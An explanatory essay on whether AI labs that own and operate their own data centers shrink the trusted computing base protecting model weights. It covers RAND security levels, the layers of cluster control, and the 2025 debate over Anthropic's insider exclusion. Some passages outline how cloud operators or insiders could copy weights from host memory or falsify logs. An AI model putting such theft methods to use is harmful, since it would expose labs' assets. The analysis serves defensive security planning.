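# Whether self-owned data centers shrink the trusted computing base of frontier AI

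## What a trusted computing base is, and how to tell whether it has shrunk

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer system is everything that must work correctly and behave honestly for the system to stay secure. Engineers coined the term for hardware and software, but a data center's TCB also includes people and companies. It consists of every component, person or organisation whose failure or malice could by itself break a stated security property.

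Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, often run them in data centers owned by other companies. The owner's staff can open, reprogram and switch off the machines that hold the models, which are a lab's most valuable possession. A lab that builds and runs its own data center no longer depends on that owner, so its trusted computing base (TCB) ought to be smaller. Whether it is depends on what counts as part of the TCB, and on what the lab wants to protect and from whom.

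### Where the term comes from

The standard definition of a trusted computing base (TCB) comes from the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or "Orange Book" (US Department of Defense, 1985), which replaced a 1983 version. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", meaning the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The department wanted a standard for evaluating commercial products. Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that earlier US policy had concentrated on funding research and the development of secure systems.

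The underlying idea was older. In 1972 a study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's firm described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what the program's user may do. The firm wanted it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely.

Trusted computing bases proved hard to keep small. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) used the term for the security kernel, which is the core software that enforces the access rules, together with the "trusted processes" that are allowed to break those rules. One of his examples was the program that queues print jobs on a military system. It had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the rules then barred it from deleting less classified files after printing them, so designers gave it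 an exemption. Because the exempted program could also leak secrets, proving the system secure now meant verifying both the program and the kernel.

The Department of Defense concluded that a TCB should be as simple as its job allows, since confidence falls as the code grows. Its 1985 definition also had a gap that matters for data centers. The definition was written for machines, but according to the glossary, correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms inside the TCB and on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance.

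*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. The paper shows how cryptography can remove components from the TCB. If a computer fetches a digitally signed message from an untrustworthy server and the signature checks out, the server cannot have forged the message. The server and the wires are then outside the TCB, while the checking program, the encryption and the keys remain inside it. But the paper assumes that each machine's hardware and local operating system can be trusted. On a rented cluster, another company controls the hardware and often the operating system, so that assumption is in dispute.

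Rushby proposed a different way to shrink the TCB, one closer to the case for a private site. He argued that if each user has an isolated machine with its own line to a shared file server, only the file server needs to be trusted, because physical separation isolates the users from one another. The argument holds as long as whoever controls the rooms and cables keeps the machines apart, so that person is in the TCB too.

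A component is trusted if its failure can do damage, and trustworthy if there is good reason to think it will not fail. An administrator who can read the memory of every server is trusted from her first day, before anyone knows whether she deserves it. Background checks and a clean record may make her more trustworthy over the years, but she becomes less trusted only when somebody takes away her access.

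### Model weights and where readable copies sit

A frontier lab most needs to protect its model's weights, the numbers learned in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the policy research organisation RAND, concentrates on them because they condense the data, research and computing time that went into training. The computing alone cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who copies the weights avoids paying for all of this again, and needs only chips to run the model on and a description of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may itself reveal.

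The lab also loses control over how the model is used. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that whoever steals the weights can remove the safety training the developer added before release. The lab cannot recall the stolen copy. RAND cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, and counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

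Readable copies of the weights exist in several places inside a cluster. The weights start as files in storage, usually encrypted, so only people who can get the keys can read them there. To load the model, an ordinary server (the host) typically reads the file, decrypts it and holds it in main memory. The host then passes the weights to the memory of the accelerators, the specialised AI chips that do the computing. A frontier model is too big for one accelerator, so pieces of it and intermediate results also travel over the links between chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a compromised host, a tapped link and a physical attack on the chip as separate dangers, each needing its own defence. Disk encryption doesn't protect against any of them. There can also be copies outside the cluster. In May 2025, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes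 still stored on researchers' laptops.

Frontier weights are somewhat easier to defend because they run to terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that this size makes them impossible to memorise and harder to smuggle out unseen. One terabyte, or eight trillion bits, takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and about three months over one limited to a megabit per second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such bandwidth limits are practical. Some thought them an extremely useful tool that barely hinders legitimate users, and others thought them both ineffective and ruinous to normal work.

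Research ideas are much smaller than model weights. A trick that makes training cheaper may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, which is why RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) gives ideas a separate scale of protection. A private building may help guard ideas too, but who could read a machine's memory matters mostly for protecting weights.

### Read, alter or only stop

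Calling a system "secure" is vague unless we specify which property we mean. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *Practical Principles for Computer Security*, Lampson (2006) phrased these as questions about who can read information, who can change things and how, and how prompt the service is.

These give us a test for any party to a data center. If it were malicious and acted alone, could it read the weights, alter them (or the code, or the training run) without anyone noticing, or only stop the work? An administrator with full control of the hosts can usually do all three. An engineer who can change the training software but has no access to the finished model may be able to plant a flaw in it without ever reading it. An electricity company that can do nothing but cut the current can only stop the work. An honest technician whose password has been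 stolen counts as malicious here, because the thief can use the technician's access.

The same party can be inside the TCB for one security property and outside it for another. Lampson and colleagues asked that a system be "fail-secure", meaning that when a part outside the TCB fails, the system may wrongly refuse access but will never wrongly give it. A power cut on a well-designed cluster can make the weights unavailable, but it doesn't expose them. The electricity company is therefore in the TCB for availability but not for confidentiality, so a lab doesn't make its weights more secret by building its own power plant.

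Published work on AI security differs in scope. RAND's 2024 scale covers only theft. RAND acknowledged that integrity and availability matter but left them aside. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. The difference matters because sabotage can be covert, and Thiergart has warned of tampering that is very hard to detect and may have only a gradual effect at first, yet leads to underperformance and uses up resources.

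The test has to be applied to individuals and organisations separately, because an organisation may be able to act alone even when none of its employees can. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues require dual authorisation for critical operations on the most sensitive models, meaning that two people must approve each one. If the rule works, neither person can succeed alone, so both pass the test. Whoever administers the approval system may still fail it, and so may the employer of the two approvers. A cloud company can order both employees to approve, or replace them with two who will, so it counts as one party however many of its staff must approve.

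### Five levels of attacker

How much a party can be trusted also depends on who is trying to corrupt it. RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 protects against amateurs and untargeted mass attacks. SL2 covers professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. SL3 adds criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, the kind that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the handful of top-priority operations by the most capable states; Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues picture the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

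In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unattainable. Nevo wrote the following year, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the attacks SL5 is meant to withstand. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most labs had nearly finished SL2 and were moving into SL3.

At SL1 and SL2, the threat does not include insiders, and RAND lists cloud providers' data centers among the protections at SL1 because a small organisation gains a good deal of security by using a modern cloud. From SL3 upward, the people who run the machines count as possible attackers, including a cloud's administrators. The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If the layers really are independent, few people could carry out an attack alone.

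### Three meanings of "shrink"

A claim that a TCB has shrunk may mean that fewer organisations could break the property, that fewer people and components could, or that the same people and components are now better inspected and controlled. A move to a new data center can improve some of these and worsen others.

Suppose a lab rents its cluster from a cloud company with 50 vetted administrators, each of whom could read the weights. The lab then builds its own site and hires its own 50 administrators. There is now one fewer organisation to trust, but the same number of administrators. The change in control is harder to judge. The lab can now choose, vet, monitor and dismiss these people itself, but it knows less about 50 new hires than the cloud company knew about its long-standing staff, and its vetting and logging are also new. Control may well be worse for the first year or two.

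A toy calculation shows what is being traded. Let *q* be the chance, in one year, that the cloud company fails as a whole, through an order from its management or a break-in to a tool that controls every server. Let *n* be the number of administrators, and *p* the chance that any one of them, independently of the others, steals the weights or lets an attacker take over their account. The chance of at least one breach is then

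1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The lab itself needs trust in every case, so the formula leaves it out. The inputs below are invented.

| Arrangement | *q* | *n* | *p* | Chance of a breach in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, vetted staff | 1% | 50 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Own site, equally reliable staff | 0 | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Own site, staff twice as risky | 0 | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
| Own site, half as many staff, twice as risky | 0 | 25 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
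| Rented, but only 10 staff can reach the weights | 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 2.0% |

With these numbers, owning the data center lowers the risk only if the risk per new administrator stays below about 0.12%. The risk is lowest when the lab keeps renting and removes most of the cloud staff's access to the weights, for example with confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield a program's memory from the machine's administrators. The ranking depends on the inputs. If the cloud company as a whole were the most likely to betray the lab, with *q* at 10%, reducing the number of its staff with access would not bring the risk below that of a self-owned site with equally reliable people.

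The formula understates the risk because it treats betrayal as random. A serious attacker will look through the 50 people for one with debts or a relative abroad, so *p* rises with the attacker's patience and budget. This is a reason to reduce *n*, but RAND's experts disagreed about how far. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to something like the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

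Lampson and colleagues define the TCB so that anything outside it can misbehave without harming security. By that definition, the TCB shrinks only when people or components lose access. Closer supervision makes the 50 administrators more trustworthy but leaves all of them inside the TCB. A TCB's size and its trustworthiness are still connected. The Department of Defense put systems whose security was added later in its lower evaluation classes because their TCB included nearly the whole machine, and no evaluator could test it all.

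## Who controls each layer, from public cloud to self-run campus

A lab can own one part of a data center, rent another and leave a third to a contractor, so many arrangements are possible between full ownership and full rental.

The usual labels do little to show where a site falls between public cloud and self-run campus. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US standards agency, defines a "private cloud" as one for the exclusive use of a single organisation. That organisation, an outside company or both together may own, manage and operate it, on or off the organisation's premises. A lab could therefore have a private cloud without employing any of the people who run it.

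The word "control" is used just as loosely. In Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?*, analyst Jack Gold explained OpenAI's Stargate project and Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack, a company that builds and rents out AI data centers, as a bid for control over costs, supply and customisation. These are different from control over who can log in to a server. Gold also expected such projects to keep model development confidential, but that depends on who runs the machines.

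### Seven layers and four questions

The bottom layer of a facility is the land and the building's shell. The next layers are the power and cooling plant, then the racks of servers and accelerators. Each server contains firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware, and a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart or reprogram the server remotely. A separate management network links these controllers. The host's operating system is the next layer, sometimes with a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Scheduling software then assigns jobs to machines, and identity software controls who may log in. Guards and technicians are their own layer, though they work in most of the others.

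*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, examines only the computing environment and leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to separate work. That division is convenient for writing standards, but a technician with a key to the hall and a password for the servers has access to both the building and the computing environment every day.

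For each layer, a lab can ask who legally owns it, who operates it day to day, who may enter the room or open the machine, and who holds the administrator credentials. These credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let someone change the system or read what is on it.

### The main arrangements

In a shared public cloud, the provider runs everything up to the hypervisor, and the lab rents virtual machines on top. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is typical. The client is responsible for its data, its applications, access to both, and the operating system inside each virtual machine, while CoreWeave is responsible for the physical, network, compute and platform layers. Google Cloud spreads its customers' data across shared machines, with exceptions such as servers reserved for one customer. Guo and Tomlinson warn that on shared hardware, an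 attacker could break out of a virtual machine into the host, or find remnants of another customer's data in accelerator memory that wasn't properly cleared.

A cloud provider can also dedicate a whole cluster to one lab, as AWS did for Anthropic with Project Rainier. This removes other customers from the cluster, but the provider's administrators keep their access.

Bare-metal rental also removes the hypervisor and gives the lab whole physical machines. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* describes this set-up at CoreWeave, where nearly all customers take whole machines anyway. Two competitors, Nebius and Crusoe, don't split their machines either but have kept a hypervisor for its other benefits.

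The provider still controls what lies underneath. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* describes software that NVIDIA offers providers for this purpose. The software finds each new server through its BMC, checks it, updates its firmware and manages the passwords for the BMC and the start-up firmware. It then serves the server an operating system over the network, hands it to the tenant, and cleans it when the tenant leaves. NVIDIA says the software also locks tenants out of these management interfaces.

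The provider can also control the network card. In NVIDIA's design, the card has its own processor and operating system, and checks the provider's control software for new settings every 30 seconds. It appears to the tenant's server as an ordinary card because the design treats that server as untrusted, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Solutions*. This is reasonable protection for the provider, but when the tenant is an AI lab, it means the provider manages a layer below the lab's own administrators that they cannot manage themselves.

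The provider may also supply operating system software. CoreWeave publishes system images and accelerator drivers for its managed clusters, and customers choose how to roll them out. It limits its employees' access to customer data to critical operations, which implies that some employees can get access. Newer chip-rental companies like CoreWeave, known in the industry as neoclouds, may also rent their data centers from another company. Applied Digital leases two data centers in Ellendale, North Dakota, to CoreWeave.

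Some labs lease chips in a building that a third party operates for them alone. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct as an arrangement in which partners secure the real estate and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing. Macquarie (2026) announced a similar venture, Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. "Operating" a site could mean keeping the chillers running or administering every server, and the partners did not specify which in their announcement.

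A lab can instead lease the building and run its own machines inside. *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), a guide by the law firm BCLP, assigns responsibility for the physical environment and core infrastructure to the landlord, and for the security and operation of the tenant's servers and models to the tenant.

The landlord's involvement in a leased data center varies widely. *Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026) explains that some tenants take on nearly all the maintenance to keep the landlord out once the shell is built. Others, especially those who have never run a data center, have the landlord maintain everything except the tenant's own property. In a middle arrangement, the landlord maintains the building and its systems while the tenant maintains the leased halls.

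Tenants and data center operators also negotiate who controls physical access. Under STACK Infrastructure's *STACK Lease Policies and Procedures Exhibit C* (2025), people enter with personal access cards, and a tenant may not let anyone into the building, or even into its own premises, except as the rules provide. Google takes more control when it puts servers in other companies' data centers. As of 2024, it ran its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors there, independent of the building operator's.

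At the self-run end of the range, the lab owns the site and employs the people who run it. The same site can also serve as a rented cloud for another lab. SpaceX trains its Grok models at Colossus and rents part of the capacity to Anthropic, according to the company filing quoted by Willison (2026). Where a parent company owns the site, as Google does for Google DeepMind, the parent's staff usually run it, and whether they count as outsiders depends on how independent the lab is from its parent.

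The table shows who usually runs each layer and holds its keys or credentials, whoever has title. Individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Land and shell | Power and cooling | Racks and accelerators | Firmware and management network | Host system and hypervisor | Scheduling and identity | Guards and technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public cloud | Cloud or its landlord | Cloud or its landlord | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud; lab runs the virtual machines | Cloud; lab manages its own users | Cloud or its landlord |
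| Cluster dedicated to one lab | Cloud or its landlord | Cloud or its landlord | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud | Cloud; lab manages its own users | Cloud or its landlord |
| Bare-metal rental | Neocloud or its landlord | Neocloud or its landlord | Neocloud | Neocloud | Lab, often on the neocloud's system image | Shared | Neocloud or its landlord |
| Leased chips, third-party operator | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator or lab | Operator or lab | Usually lab | Operator |
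| Leased shell, lab's own machines | Landlord or lab | Landlord or lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Landlord at the gate, lab in the halls |
| Lab owns and operates | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Parent owns and operates | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent | Parent and lab | Parent |

### Why legal title matters least

Legal title lets its holder sell an asset, borrow against it and decide what happens when a lease ends, but it doesn't provide login access. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes a deal in which investors led by Apollo's funds committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic. A company created for the deal owns the chips, and Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Such a company could own every chip in a cluster without being able to read the model weights.

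A single site can also have several owners and tenants. According to a contract attached to TeraWulf's *Form 10-K*, the developer Aligned owns a property in Hale County, Texas, and leases part of it to FS AB, which leases space to Fluidstack. Google may own some of the equipment inside. The leases don't identify who administers the servers.

Conversely, a customer can own the whole building and run none of the computers in it. AWS (2025) introduced AWS AI Factories for governments and large companies. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS deploys and manages the machines, both in buildings the customer owns and in leased space.

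Lenders also distinguish ownership from operation. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that rating agencies assess a data center's manager and operator independently, and that a weak manager can limit the rating of the bond that finances the site, even if the lease is well drafted.

Operation, entry and credentials matter more than legal ownership because they give people access to the machines. An administrator with the right credentials may be able to copy a server's memory remotely. Someone with a key to the hall can pull out a disk or tap a cable, though with more effort and in view of the cameras. The operator usually chooses who gets both the keys and the credentials, so a lab should identify the operator first. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists six places where people have privileged access (host, hypervisor, storage, network, data center and support), and a company could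 staff all of them without owning anything on the site.

Legal ownership still matters when it allows control to change hands, although such events are rare and an administrator has access every working day. If Fluidstack became insolvent or failed to pay its rent in Hale County, Google could take over its sublease, and in some circumstances would have to. The hall would then have a new tenant, which might bring in new staff. Bishop and Kuschel note that tenants may try to stop a landlord from selling to their competitors, and they advise negotiating a right to replace the operator.

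### Owning the chips or staffing the halls

Suppose Lab A buys its accelerators and hires a company to run them, while Lab B leases its building and accelerators but staffs the data center with its own employees.

At Lab A, the operator's technicians enter the halls, and the operator's administrators set the BMC passwords and manage the hosts. Because the operator has full control of the hosts, it is in Lab A's TCB for confidentiality, integrity and availability, even though Lab A owns every chip.

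Lab B's employees set the passwords when the machines arrive, control the doors and replace broken parts. If the landlord is not allowed into the halls and the leasing company has no login, neither can read the weights on its own. The landlord can still stop the work if it runs the power and cooling, and the leasing company may be able to take back the chips if Lab B defaults. Lab B therefore needs the right to wipe or destroy every disk before equipment leaves the site. It must also vet and supervise more of its own employees than Lab A does, because it does the operator's job itself.

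So although Lab A owns more than Lab B, its TCB for confidentiality includes one more organisation. Both labs still depend on their own staff and on whoever designed and built the equipment.

Small changes to the contracts could narrow or close the gap. Lab A could keep all the administrator credentials and hire the operator only to swap parts and maintain the cooling. The operator's technicians could then touch the machines but not log in, so stealing the weights would take a physical attack. Lab B could lose its advantage if its contract gave the leasing company BMC passwords to monitor the chips remotely.

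## The company that runs the cluster and its administrators

When a lab starts running its own cluster, the previous operator loses access to the weights. This is the clearest gain of self-operation, because an operator can reach a customer's model with the ordinary access that comes with the job.

### What an operator can reach

When a lab rents ordinary cloud machines to serve its model, the stored weights are encrypted, but in many clouds the provider also runs the service that holds its customers' keys. Separate teams may control the files and the keys, but both teams work for the provider.

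Once the model loads, anyone with full administrator rights on the host can copy the readable weights from its memory. A hypervisor administrator can do the same from the layer below by pausing the virtual machine and saving its memory to a file. The lab's software inside the virtual machine may detect only a short delay.

Maintenance gives an operator more ways to access the model. When a server crashes, it may write part of its memory to disk for engineers to study, and that file can contain pieces of the model. Support engineers sometimes get a temporary login to diagnose a fault. The operator also decides which physical machine a new job starts on, so it could send the job and its keys to a machine it has tampered with. Its staff can also enter the data hall and open a server.

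The same rights let an operator alter the training code, replace a weights file or suspend the lab's account. The operator also produces most of the evidence the lab would need to catch it, such as entry logs, camera footage and records of which machine ran which job.

If the lab runs the site itself, its own employees take over all these powers. Somebody still has to restart crashed servers, but the people who do it no longer take orders from a second company's management.

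### Rival products and court orders

A company can misuse its access as a matter of policy, which no individual administrator can do. It has the most reason to do so when it competes with its customer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell their own AI models and also host Anthropic's. SpaceX rents part of its Colossus site to Anthropic and trains Grok there. Such an operator could study a stolen model's architecture or use the model to train its own, whereas an operator that doesn't develop models would have to find a buyer.

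Even without reading any weights, a competing operator knows roughly when a large training run begins, how many chips it uses, how long it lasts and how fast customer demand is growing. Contracts can forbid the operator to share this with its own model developers, but the lab can hardly check whether it complies.

The operators also have some interest in keeping the models secure. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic and have invested in it, so they would lose money if its models leaked.

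Governments can also compel an operator to hand over data it holds. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control even if the data is stored abroad, and a court can forbid the provider from telling the customer. The law was written with emails and business records in mind, and an order for model weights would be unusual. Still, an operator can be forced to hand over the weights in readable form unless it has only encrypted files.

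A government can still order a lab that runs its own site to hand over data, but then the lab knows about the order, and its lawyers can contest it before any data leaves. In 2017 the US Justice Department advised prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself, rather than from its cloud provider, if this would not compromise the investigation. Running its own site therefore mainly protects a lab from orders it would never have heard about, and from foreign governments that have power over an outside operator but not over the lab. A lab that builds in another country gives up some of its protection from foreign governments.

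### The 2025 dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

The fullest public argument about how far a lab must trust its operators began in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He argued that the security of a lab's model weights is "at most as good as its compute providers' security". He published the post on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models.

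A provider's poor security need not expose the weights if the provider holds them only in encrypted form and the keys go only to hardware it can't read. On ordinary cloud machines, poor security can expose the weights because the provider could read them if it chose to.

Habryka's complaint concerned Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. For its more dangerous models, Anthropic had to meet a security standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which meant being "highly protected" against most attackers trying to steal the weights. The policy's list of attackers included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and "corporate espionage teams".

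Habryka inferred from the number of cloud regions offering Claude that copies of the weights sat in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. A senior executive at one of these companies could order an espionage team to steal the weights. The team might falsify the entry logs, or redirect a new server's traffic to a different machine. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof logs at these sites, and thought that even if it did, the provider could mislead Anthropic about where the servers were.

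He argued that a competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running server without much difficulty. He cited Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, which recommends protections that he said were mostly not yet standard in data centers. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise, though he did not consider its choice of hosts especially reckless.

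Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He could not discuss specific partners. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with an executive's backing. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that an amendment of May 14, 2025 dealt with the concern, and he also commented off the record.

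That amendment excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the amendment as a minor revision to a footnote. The footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone with lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or the ability to request temporary access. It did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic.

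Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, thought the exclusion covered Habryka's scenario. He cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and argued that people with authorised access form a natural group whoever employs them. He wrote that they are all hard to defend against, and that the company has its own reasons to keep the group small and vetted. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups obtaining the models. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was no more capable than it was then.

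Habryka replied that he had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in security, and that they read "insiders" as people working for Anthropic. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas he and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100. If both figures are roughly right, Karnofsky's reading excludes at least 20 times as many people as they expected.

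Karnofsky did not think that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber outsiders among those who did. Habryka pointed out that the footnote was about access to the systems, which a data center manager can have without permission to see the weights.

Karnofsky then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights, and that even after asking around he was not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. This made the exclusion narrower, so Habryka's complaint applied again, because a cloud executive with no permission to see the weights would no longer count as a sophisticated insider. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he was not personally confident of it. The two did not settle the matter, and Habryka put 75%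 on a neutral third party agreeing with his reading.

Anthropic's explanation of the amendment favours the narrow reading. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the exclusion by citing the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft". That phrase fits a lab's own staff much better than the staff of three cloud companies.

The definition of "insider" affects whether Anthropic kept its word, but not who can read the weights. If provider staff count as insiders, Anthropic has only excluded them from the threats it promises to stop, and they remain in its trusted computing base.

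### Could the provider's staff really do it?

One commenter in the thread disputed the technical premise, arguing that physical access to a server is very different from being able to read its data. AWS builds its servers around a system called Nitro, which it designed so that even its most privileged personnel cannot reach customer data. The commenter stressed that these restrictions are built into the hardware, and that the security firm NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims.

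Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He thought a mildly sophisticated team could get readable weights from the median rack running Claude.

The two arguments concern different attackers. A system like Nitro may well stop a single administrator with a login, and if so, it removes thousands of people from the TCB without the AI developer needing its own data center. But AWS designs Nitro and issues its updates, so a customer still has to trust AWS as a company. Habryka imagined the thief as an executive who could command several teams at once, and a system like Nitro gives weaker protection against an executive of the company that designs it.

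An executive might not want to do it. Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a corporate espionage team capable of such work. He estimated about a 6% chance that, within the next year, any of them would think it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights in a similar way.

Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science Corporation, thought even this estimate was far too high. He argued on Twitter that if Microsoft were caught, the damage would far exceed any gain and executives would face prison. He put the chance that Microsoft had a team attacking its own American customers at about zero. Habryka cited Volkswagen, whose managers cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller reward, but he gave no example of a cloud company stealing a customer's model.

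Habryka also sketched conditions under which theft might look profitable. Suppose 30% of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, stealing the weights raises its chance of having it by 10 percentage points, and the risk of discovery is 10%. The expected gain is 3% of the company's value, so theft is profitable unless getting caught would cost the company more than 30% of its value. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which falls on the executives who make the decision rather than on shareholders. That is a good reason to expect fewer thefts than the calculation implies.

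Even Habryka's 6% only slightly strengthens the case for ownership. Split equally among three companies acting independently, it comes to about 2% each. The earlier toy comparison of renting and owning put the chance of the cloud company failing as a whole at 1%. Doubling that chance raises the break-even risk per new administrator only from about 0.12% to 0.14% a year. The cloud's vetted staff carry a risk of 0.1%, so a lab whose new administrators were 50% riskier than them would still be worse off on its own site. The calculation also assumes that every attempt succeeds and targets this particular lab, which favours ownership.

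A lab that uses all three providers faces a higher risk, because a theft from any one of them is enough. If the number of administrators somehow stayed at 50, the break-even figure would rise to about 0.22%.

### What Anthropic has promised since

Habryka suggested adding an explicit exception for major compute providers, replacing the word "insider", or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

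Anthropic rewrote the entire policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, includes none of these suggestions. It doesn't name any compute providers. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but no longer commits in advance to specific lists of controls for future models. The officer responsible for the policy must check that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it.

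Anthropic recommends stronger security for the whole industry. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research or replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. It does not commit to reaching that level alone, but it promises to fund ambitious security research and had launched the first of those projects by April 2026.

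The recommendations for automated AI research also address rival companies. Companies bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google could then host Anthropic's models without counting as an attacker, but its ability to read them would not change, so Anthropic would be relying on the regime to make Google trustworthy.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its current practice more specifically. It aimed to protect the weights of its ASL-3 models against most non-state attackers, including corporate spies, and listed cloud infrastructure compromise among six routes of attack. It still excluded sophisticated insiders and defined them as before, so the ambiguity that Habryka and Karnofsky had argued over three months earlier remained.

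The report lists ten notable controls, including limits on how fast data can leave sensitive environments, approval by a second employee for access to the weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. These should hinder someone who steals an Anthropic employee's password, but they do much less against the cloud company. For example, the cloud's own policy software enforces the rule against writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter, so an operator that controls this software could presumably switch the rule off.

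The same report lists where customers could use each model. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Opening a private data center would not have removed any of those three from the TCB for that model, because each would still have had a copy. A self-run site removes an operator from the TCB only if the lab also takes back every readable copy the operator holds. This is easiest for models the lab has not released. If the operator sells access to the model through its cloud, the lab has to give up that sales channel.

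### Large operators may be better at security

A lab that takes over running its data centers from Amazon or Google replaces an experienced operator with a beginner. The large cloud companies have run data centers for many years and can spread the cost of vetting, monitoring and custom hardware over millions of customers. AWS also runs clouds for secret and top-secret government work, and Anthropic serves a national-security version of Claude from them.

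The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report on Microsoft is the best-known evidence that large cloud providers are not necessarily secure. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen 2016 Microsoft signing key to forge logins and break into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department, a customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented it, called the company's security culture inadequate, and noted that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had got the key.

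Microsoft has changed a good deal in the three years since. It tied part of its executives' pay to security, and in April 2025 it reported that it had moved the service that signs consumer logins onto confidential-computing machines. But that summer the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in its identity system that could have given an attacker administrator rights over almost any customer's account. Microsoft fixed it within days and reported no sign of abuse. The outside check on its progress has weakened because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

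Another incident from 2025 supports the case for large operators. In July, attackers including Chinese state groups exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into servers that customers ran on their own premises. The version that Microsoft hosted was unaffected. Organisations that ran their own servers had to patch them themselves, and many did not do so in time.

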